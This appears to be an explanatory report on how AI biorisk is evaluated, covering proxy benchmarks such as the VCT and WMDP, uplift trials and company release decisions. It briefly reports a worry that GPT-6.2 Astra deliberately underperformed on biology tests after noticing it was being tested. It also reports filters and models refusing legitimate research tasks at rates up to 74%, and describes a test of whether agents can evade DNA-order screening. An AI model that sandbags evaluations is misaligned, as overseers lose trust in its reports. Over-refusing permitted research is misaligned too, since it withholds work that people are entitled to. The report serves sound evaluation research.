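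The same scales describe a model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, so a model with a logical reasoning ability of 4 should usually manage a question that demands 2. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Their creators present all three benchmarks as tests of reasoning. But GSM8K's school problems demand reasoning at about level 1 or 2, the hard OlymMATH problems reach 4 or 5, and GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. An evaluator who chose a proxy task because it was labelled "reasoning" could therefore badly misjudge how a model would perform on the target task.

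To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the question's ratings. They measured its accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. Pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They compared the scales with two predictors that used the wording of the question, and these were the averages across models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

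| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Word embeddings turn words into numbers, so that questions with similar wording end up close together, even when they require very different abilities. On new benchmarks, word embeddings did worse than guessing, scoring only 0.40 for GPT-4o.

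The ratings did much better and, unlike an observational scaling law, required no results from the new benchmark. But they worked less well for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 often succeeded even at level 5. Evaluators of dangerous abilities care most about strong models and hard tasks, where these predictions are based on the least data. The scales also cover only written questions that a model answers alone, so they leave out physical work and the person using the model.

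### A proposal for dangerous tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a task embedding to decide whether a proxy task is good enough to replace a dangerous target task. They offer the embedding as an example of how their approach could work, in a position paper that reports no experiments of its own.

Experts would rate each task from 0 to 1 on 18 features, which are divided into four groups. The last column of this table gives the average difference between the two tasks in the paper's worked example.

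| Group | Features | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | complexity, expertise, type of reasoning, time horizon | 0.08 |
| Knowledge | programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering, materials | 0.10 |
| Resources | tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials | 0.13 |
| Risk | detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy | 0.50 |

Researchers would then calculate a similarity score, S, for the proxy task p and the target task t:

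S = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ / (|Σ wᵢpᵢ| × |Σ wᵢtᵢ|)

Σ means the sum over all 18 features, and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Experts can use the weights to count some features more than others. For example, they might give biology a large weight when the danger is a pathogen.

A similarity score is useful only if similar tasks really do give similar results. To find out, researchers would collect many pairs of proxy and target tasks, run trials with people on both tasks in each pair, and measure the uplift. They would count a proxy as valid if its uplift had a correlation of at least 0.25 with the uplift on the target. Finally, they would fit a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as in observational scaling laws, to estimate how likely a proxy with a given similarity score is to be valid:

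P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S)))

In the worked example, the proxy task is to plan harmless laboratory work with a protein, and the target task is to plan how to obtain biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Vaccaro and colleagues give S as 0.78 and set β₀ to 0.75 and β₁ to 1.59. The sum β₀ + β₁S is then 1.99, which the sigmoid converts to an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

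### Checking the example

The 88% is not a finding about real tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues say that they assumed β₀ and β₁ for illustration, and that the ratings are hypothetical. With these values, the similarity of the tasks makes little difference to the result:

| Similarity | Chance that the proxy is valid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.78 | 88% |
| 1 | 91% |

A proxy with nothing in common with the target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. Real data might give a much steeper curve or a nearly flat one.

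Nobody can reproduce the 0.78 similarity either, because Vaccaro and colleagues refer to a set of biosecurity weights but do not publish them. If every feature counts equally, the cosine similarity of the two tasks is 0.90. Without the four risk features, it is 0.99. Giving more weight to the risk features alone would lower the similarity to 0.78 only if each of them counted nearly five times as much as any other feature.

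The printed formula is not quite a cosine similarity, because the weights appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. Doubling every weight therefore halves the score, even though only the relative sizes of the weights should matter. If each weight is 1, the two tasks in the example have a similarity of 0.06. If each weight is 1/18, so that the weights add up to 1, the similarity is 1.08.

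Even a true cosine similarity would separate these tasks poorly. An imaginary task rated 0.5 on all 18 features describes nothing in particular, yet its cosine similarity to the proxy is 0.91, slightly higher than the real target's 0.90. Ratings are never negative, so any two tasks that need every feature to some degree will score as similar.

The features are also very broad. The proxy is rated 0.7 for biology and the target 0.8, so both need a lot of biology, but these numbers don't show whether they need the same biology. One task involves making something and the other obtaining something, which may present quite different obstacles, yet their ratings are almost identical outside the risk group.

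The ratings in that group differ because the proxy was chosen to be harmless. Its potential scale is rated 0.2, and the target's is rated 0.8. Some risk features could affect a task's difficulty, since a person who has to avoid detection faces problems that a study volunteer does not. But the scale of the possible harm has no obvious bearing on whether the two tasks need the same skills, so counting it makes a proxy look like a worse match because it is safe.

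Like cosine similarity, S stays the same if the two tasks swap places or if one of them needs twice as much of everything, so it can't be used to tell which task is easier. Achille and colleagues found that a symmetric measure was a poor guide even for choosing between image networks.

### What validation would require

Vaccaro and colleagues set two different standards for a valid proxy. In the main text they require an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. A proxy that just met the lower standard would leave 94% of the squared error, and reaching an R² of 0.25 would take a correlation of 0.5. The lower standard is also easy to meet by chance. If researchers measured ten pairs of tasks whose uplifts were unrelated, they would find a correlation of 0.25 or more about a quarter of the time.

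It is also unclear how a single pair of tasks could have a correlation. Testing one model on a pair gives one uplift for the proxy and one for the target, or a single point on a graph. Vaccaro and colleagues describe calculating the correlation across all pairs, but this gives one number for the whole collection, while the sigmoid requires a separate result for each pair. Researchers would therefore have to test several models on every pair. With five models and 20 pairs, they would need 200 measurements of uplift.

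All of this requires measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can't do if the task is forbidden. They would have to fit the curve to pairs of permitted tasks and assume that it also holds for the forbidden one.

That assumption is hard to justify because permitted and forbidden tasks differ systematically. Researchers may run a target task with volunteers only if it has a low rating for potential scale, so a curve fitted to such tasks has never been checked against a target with a rating of 0.8. The curve may still hold there, but testing more permitted pairs cannot show whether it does.

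Vaccaro and colleagues write that choosing the framework's features, defining them and setting their weights all still require experiments and expert advice, and that each domain, such as biosecurity or disinformation, currently needs its own weights. They also recognise that proxy tasks do not always predict real decisions, especially when people work with AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that future work compare sets of tasks instead of single pairs, learn the weights from data, and combine expert ratings with a measure of how similar two tasks' written descriptions are. Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about written descriptions, although they tested word embeddings of an older and simpler kind than Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind.

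### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

For new models, Vaccaro and colleagues would forecast uplift, U, as a weighted sum of scores on public benchmarks, BM₁ to BMₙ:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Researchers would estimate the coefficients β from past trials. If a ten-point gain on a biology exam had usually come with a 0.3 rise in uplift, a new model's exam score would give a rough forecast of its uplift before anyone ran a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the useful benchmarks to differ by domain. For biology, they suggest combining graduate-level exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions, and for cybersecurity, combining general programming tests with tests of attack skills. They also hope the method will encourage people to write benchmarks that predict uplift well.

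The uplift ratio has no finite value when the unaided group scores zero. Researchers would have to leave such trials out, even though they include some of the most worrying results, or use another measure of uplift.

SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" are based on what happened during a trial rather than on its overall result. Vaccine research inspired the name. Once vaccine researchers have linked an immune measurement, such as the level of certain antibodies, to protection, they can learn a good deal about a new vaccine from blood samples.

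For AI models, researchers would read the participants' conversations and note where the model helped and where it failed to help. If one model warned people about a common laboratory mistake and another did not, researchers would check whether the two models also differ on benchmark questions about that mistake, and write new questions if none existed. They would also check whether the gap in the models' benchmark scores matches the gap in uplift. SecureBio thinks a few good trials could then support a much larger and cheaper programme of benchmark testing, including tests of models before release.

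A commenter on SecureBio's essay liked the idea but expected it to need many assumptions. Researchers would have to judge whether a newer model would have given a better answer, and then whether that answer would have changed the participant's chance of success. The answers people get also affect what they ask next, so an old conversation is an imperfect guide to how the same person would have done with a newer model.

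### How few results there are

Both proposals depend on past trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine published evaluations, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the research organisation RAND.

| Organisation | Topic | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plans for acquiring biological weapons | Not stated | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | Plans for acquiring biological weapons | Not stated | 2.5 (Claude Opus 4), 1.7 (Claude Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
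| RAND | Plans for biological attacks | 15 teams | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | Research tasks related to biological threats | 100 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic | Reconstruction of a virus | Not stated | 1.97 (Claude Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Claude Opus 4), 1.32 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Anthropic | Questions about weapons of mass destruction | 30 | None given |
| Meta | Plans for chemical or biological attacks | Not stated | None given |
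| Meta | Cybersecurity challenge | 62 | None given |
| Anthropic | Acquisition of an infectious virus | 24 | None given |

Only five of the nine trials report an uplift ratio, and only OpenAI published its data. The four without a ratio all found no significant effect. A formula fitted to the published ratios would leave out these four trials, in which the models may have helped little, and so could overestimate uplift.

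The ratios that do exist are hard to combine. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 2.1 for weapons acquisition plans, but a later Anthropic trial on the same topic gave 1.5 for that model. This gap is about as large as the differences between models that the formula is supposed to explain. No topic in the table has ratios for more than three named models, and a formula with three benchmarks can fit three models perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to biology.

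Researchers have since published more trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) has a newer list, which includes a study of 57 novices doing written biology tasks, in which AI models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. In that study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the novices could use several models, so the uplift is hard to link to any one model's benchmark scores. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory work attempted a harmless exercise with bacteria. The larger laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found a gap between models' benchmark scores and their practical value to novices, which is a reason to be wary of predicting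 one from the other.

These trials used different tasks, participants and measures of success, so their results do not form a single series. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants a separate programme of randomised trials to check benchmarks, because long and careful studies do not fit AI companies' release schedules. SecureBio thinks researchers might be able to repeat a large trial about once a year. If each trial tested one model, it would take three years to fit a formula with three benchmarks and a fourth year to test it on a new model. Benchmark scores typically approach the maximum within a few generations of models, so by then some of the three benchmarks might no longer distinguish between new models.

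## Virology question sets and the release decisions built on them

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so AI companies rely heavily on written tests to judge whether a new model could contribute to a biological attack. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' safety reports for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight companies had apparently published no biological evaluations.

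The most common sets were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). These invented questions about baking show how they differ:

| Test | Comparable question about baking |
|---|---|
| WMDP | Which gas does yeast give off when it ferments sugar? |
| LAB-Bench | Someone has altered one step of this published recipe. Which change would make the loaf rise again? |
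| VCT | A baker's loaf collapsed. Here are the baker's notes and a photograph. Which of these explanations fit? |

### What the tests measure

WMDP is the furthest from the target task. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The biology part that companies now use has 1,273 questions. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

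Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that falls between the harmless and general and the directly dangerous, because they could not publish instructions for weapons. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls. They also limited what they included about releasing a pathogen, because more detail could have helped an attacker. The test therefore covers some of the most dangerous steps less thoroughly.

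LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant in a biology laboratory. Its tasks include finding facts in scientific papers, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory procedures, and the model has to work out how to correct them. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* describes a successor that adds tasks on patents and clinical trials. These make it a broader test of research ability but don't bring it closer to the target task.

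The VCT comes closest of the three. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote it to measure how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, often from a mixture of text and images. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing a job. The writers tried to choose questions whose answers are not on the internet. Virologists who could search the web averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

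Models passed that mark in 2025 and have kept improving. The table's first model score comes from Chan and colleagues, and the others come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22% |
| Best model in the original study (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
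| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% |

A model's WMDP score poorly predicts its VCT score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small coding model, with three other models that anyone can download. Meta used the 101 VCT questions without images and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which has 200 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio.

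| | WMDP, biology | MBCT | VCT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not given | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86% | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83% | 39% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86% | 47% | 41% |
| CWM | 78% | 33% | 24% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP but about 13 points apart on the VCT. The margins of error on the VCT scores are 6 to 8 points, so the gap is probably real, although its size is uncertain. An evaluator with only the WMDP scores would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

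### Is the proxy task really easier?

Companies first used tests like these to rule danger out. The argument has three premises:

1. The proxy task is no harder than the target task, so any model that could perform the target task would also pass the proxy.
2. The evaluators elicited the model's full ability.
3. The model failed the proxy.

If all three are true, the model cannot perform the target task.

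Li and colleagues designed WMDP with something like the first premise in mind. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Failing questions about components is good evidence of inability, because a model that doesn't know the components of a weapon can hardly explain how to build the whole. Failing questions about neighbouring knowledge is weaker evidence, because someone who knows one recipe often knows similar ones, but not always. Li and colleagues conclude only that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

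The VCT is more realistic but fits the premise less well. The virologists who averaged 22% do virology for a living, so a low score does not show that someone is unable to do the work. Comparing a model with experts shows which answers these questions better, but a model that does worse than a virologist could still help a novice, who knows much less than either.

Models soon pass an easy test, and it can then no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Models take longer to pass a harder test, but failing it is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

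### Refusals and other causes of low scores

The second premise fails whenever a model could have done better than it did, and refusals are the clearest case. SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion test measures whether an AI agent could get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with all their safeguards refused every request, which would be a score of zero if refusals counted as failures. A "railfree" version, which had no external filters and had not learned to refuse, scored 69.8%.

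Evaluators without access to unfiltered versions of a model may measure the filter instead of the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on 61 legitimate research tasks, in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. If refusals counted as failures, a model that refused 74% of the tasks could score at most 26%, however capable it was.

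Most of the refusals came from filters that blocked a request before the model could work on it. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than a second set of tasks with hidden hazards. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to alarming words such as "pathogen", which any virology test will contain. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar problem. Turner asked AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the job by hand.

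SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its VCT scores. This is better than marking them wrong, but the score then covers only the questions the model answered. If a model tends to refuse the most specialised questions, the remaining ones may be easier, which would make the score too high.

Small technical faults can also lower scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), some models copied a dollar sign from the answer format into their replies, and the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Meta had a similar problem with CWM and Llama 4 Maverick, and used another model to extract the models' intended answers before scoring them.

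Tools matter more. In Meta's tests, all four models scored below the expert baseline on every part of LAB-Bench except the one about scientific papers, where a search tool raised their scores sharply. Testing without the tool would have badly understated what someone with one could get from the same models.

Users can also retrain a model whose files they can download. Meta did not test for this with CWM because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But Meta released CWM for anyone to download, including such experts. Its results therefore show what a user without this expertise could get from the model, but provide little evidence about what an expert could get.

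Evaluators have no reliable remedy for a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed on the biology tests. The worry comes more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores, which can't show on their own whether it happened.

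### What counts as failing

The third premise requires a pass mark and a test long enough to show whether a model is above or below it. CWM scored 23.8% on the VCT, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Virologists score 22%, which is within that margin, so Meta's test can't establish whether the model is better or worse than they are.

Thresholds can also be hard to interpret. For a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the score of participants who had only the internet. Those participants scored 25%, so, as Ho and Berg point out, participants with the model would have needed 125% to reach the threshold. Anthropic did not report whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached the threshold, however useful it was.

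### Leaked answers, guessing and saturation

Other errors make scores too high. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may find the right option without knowing the subject. These errors undermine a rule-in inference, which assumes that a high score reflects knowledge of the subject. They don't undermine a rule-out inference, since a model that fails a test despite having seen the answers must be weak.

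Leakage is a particular risk for WMDP because Li and colleagues published the questions, and developers train models on large amounts of web text. SecureBio has kept several newer tests private, according to its *2025 in Review*. One of them, World-Class Biology, covers facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know, and it requires a written answer instead of offering multiple choice.

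Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests by a predictable amount. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score with four options is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, CWM's 78% on the biology part of WMDP would mean that it answered about 71% of the questions correctly without guessing. The real figure could be lower, because a model can often eliminate an implausible option even when it has to guess.

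Tests can make lucky guesses much rarer by allowing any number of the options to be correct. A question with five statements then has 32 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Meta wrote questions of this type about laboratory work, along with others that had one correct option. Its four models scored between 70% and 77% on the single-answer questions but only 29% to 42% on those that could have several. Guessing probably explains some of that difference, but the two sets also contain different questions, and finding every correct option takes more knowledge than finding one.

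Test writers have made other changes for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answer, and a virology troubleshooting test with multiple correct options. SecureBio has revised the VCT to make shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts contributed little to its original score.

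A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. By June 2025, most public biology tests were saturated, and Ho and Berg judged that the VCT was the only one of the three main tests that was not. Saturation also weakens forecasting methods based on observational scaling laws, because two models can both have nearly perfect scores even if one is much more capable.

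The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is about 61%, so the test still isn't saturated. But it lost most of its value for ruling out danger once models outscored the experts, which happened while the models were still getting more than half the questions wrong.

### When models began to pass

Anthropic was the first large company to act on this problem. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4, and called the decision precautionary and provisional. Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that the model could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still considered the decision largely justified because the tests had made the danger plausible.

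OpenAI made a similar decision later that year. Its safety policy classifies a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, and then the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. According to an OpenAI page preserved by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

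Both companies tightened their safeguards because an argument for safety had failed. Neither claimed to have shown that its models were dangerous, which would have been a rule-in inference. This approach is reasonable if wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than a false alarm. It also means that a "High" rating is not a finding that the model can help a novice build a weapon.

The precaution has since become routine. In 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest. The rule-out argument now matters more at the next threshold. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, Anthropic had evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic training pursue known biological weapons, but judged that the model did not cross its higher threshold, which concerns help for experts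 and new kinds of weapon. Tests of known laboratory methods are less relevant to that threshold, because experts already know the methods and a new weapon would require research.

Developers of other models still use the older tests to argue that a release is acceptable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's effect on biological risk as "Limited", partly because of its results on the VCT and other SecureBio tests.

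Meta argued that releasing CWM would add little risk because CWM was no better at biology than models that anyone could already download. Meta could not easily have argued that CWM had failed the VCT, because it had roughly matched the experts. The comparison with existing models only requires the tests to rank the models correctly, so it can hold even if the proxy task is not easier than the target task.

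But the comparison uses the existing models as its standard, so if gpt-oss-120b were already dangerous, another model just as dangerous would pass. It also assumes that attackers could get no more out of CWM by retraining it than they could out of the other models. Meta did not test this assumption.

### The tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has one group of biology tests for the High level and another for the more serious Critical level. OpenAI again rated the models High in biology. Mowshowitz reports slightly lower results than before on the High tests and a small overall improvement on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the models belong at the Critical level but is not confident about this.

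*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some newer kinds of test that OpenAI also tried. In one of these, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. With so few results, however, a handful of lucky predictions could make a model look much better than it is.

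EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new methods for making predictions in biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It considers the benchmark a useful proxy for the open-ended creativity that could lead someone towards unforeseen threats.

The most ambitious test simulated laboratory work. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and to design a two-stage check of the results. This work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiments, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from its mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody guided it once a run had started.

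This simulation is much closer to a whole project than a set of questions is. But it includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, and it assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which a lone attacker would probably not have. It also tested the model working alone, so it can't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be a cause for concern, so the test can't be used to rule out the danger or trigger new safeguards.

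OpenAI came closer to the target task in an exercise with two leading experts on pandemics. They used a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting and tried to get it to reveal sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. They wrote short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They concluded in their report that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. The simple prompts reasonably imitated a novice, but the exercise is much weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model with more effort.

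SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and published a summary on 2 December. The new model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. It scored far above the typical expert on all of them. SecureBio concluded that the model's abilities had changed in mixed ways, without a distinct jump.

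Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test when OpenAI's external filters were off, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI protects its models both with these filters and by training them to refuse. It then supplied an updated version that refused every request. When on, the filters had blocked these requests throughout, but an attacker might find a way past them, so it matters that the model also refuses.

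### What a pass proves

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these tests is a good sign, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". They give the VCT more credit than the others because it is difficult and covers practical know-how. But no written test measures physical skill with laboratory equipment, and few provide much evidence about whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory. Turner's review is also mainly about the gap between test scores and real-world risk. Chan and colleagues likewise say that a model can beat virologists at diagnosing problems on the VCT without being able to carry out an experiment from start to finish. So far, written tests have shown larger benefits for novices than laboratory trials have.

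These objections do not show that the models are safe. Ho and Berg note that virology experts do not see physical skill as a clearly bigger obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Good advice might be what those people lack, and the VCT does measure the quality of advice.

In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio describes three of its tasks as "informative proxy steps" that cover part of the path to an attack, and it does not claim that its tests reproduce the attack itself. Its case for such tests is mainly practical. SecureBio publishes results for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with the same settings, so readers can compare them and see when a test is becoming saturated. Companies' own tests seldom allow this because each company usually runs its private tests only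 on its own models.

Written tests are also fast enough to affect a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later, in time for OpenAI to fix the missing refusals before the launch on 17 November. A large trial with people can take months, so its results would have come too late.

There is some evidence that success on these tasks carries over to physical work. In one of SecureBio's tests, models write the code that controls a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues report three experiments in which a robot followed code from OpenAI's o4-mini and correctly assembled pieces of DNA. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's team, presents laboratory checks of this kind as confirmation that the abilities are real. These checks show that the code works, but the robot did the handling, so they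 don't show whether a novice with a pipette would have succeeded with the same model's help.

The best VCT result rose from 44% in 2025 to about 61% in late 2026, but OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's tests for that level can no longer rule out the danger, so it has little reason to change the rating if scores rise further. To change it, the company would need evidence about what people can do with the model's help.

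## Novices with AI models: written tasks compared with laboratory work

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI models help novices. Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, gave novices difficult written tasks in biology. The non-profit group Active Site had novices do physical work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Both studies compared people who had the internet and AI models with people who had only the internet, and both used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with models gave correct answers far more often in the written study, but in the laboratory they were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks.

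### The written study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers two groups of participants. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered questions from six tests. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in both conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

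Overall, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In their abstract, the researchers describe these novices as "4.16× more accurate", but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Without models, novices were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. (The researchers give it as over 17%.) Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as success becomes more common. If accuracy started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise it only to 81%.

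The gain varied widely between tests:

| Test | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17% | 78% | not tested |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | not tested |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this does not show that novices with models match experts in general.

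Models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. On that test, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which participants did no better with models. The researchers think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper for the task. Participants then had to interpret a paper instead of finding one, and models may help more with finding. This is plausible, but the test also had faults. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests.

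The study has other weaknesses. All the results on six of the eight benchmarks come from the same ten people. Participants knew when they had access to AI models, and some found questions from two of the public tests online. But the overall gain is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Participants were also too confident. When those with models were completely sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average. A wrong answer matters little in a written test, but acting on one in a laboratory can waste days of work.

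### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models.

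The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran with their safety classifiers off, so those filters could not have held participants back.

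An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet group. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code numbers, and two coordinators mixed both groups' samples before assessment. The statisticians were also blind to the groups. Active Site registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not choose a more favourable one later. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study, but before it learned who was in which group.

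The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
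| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

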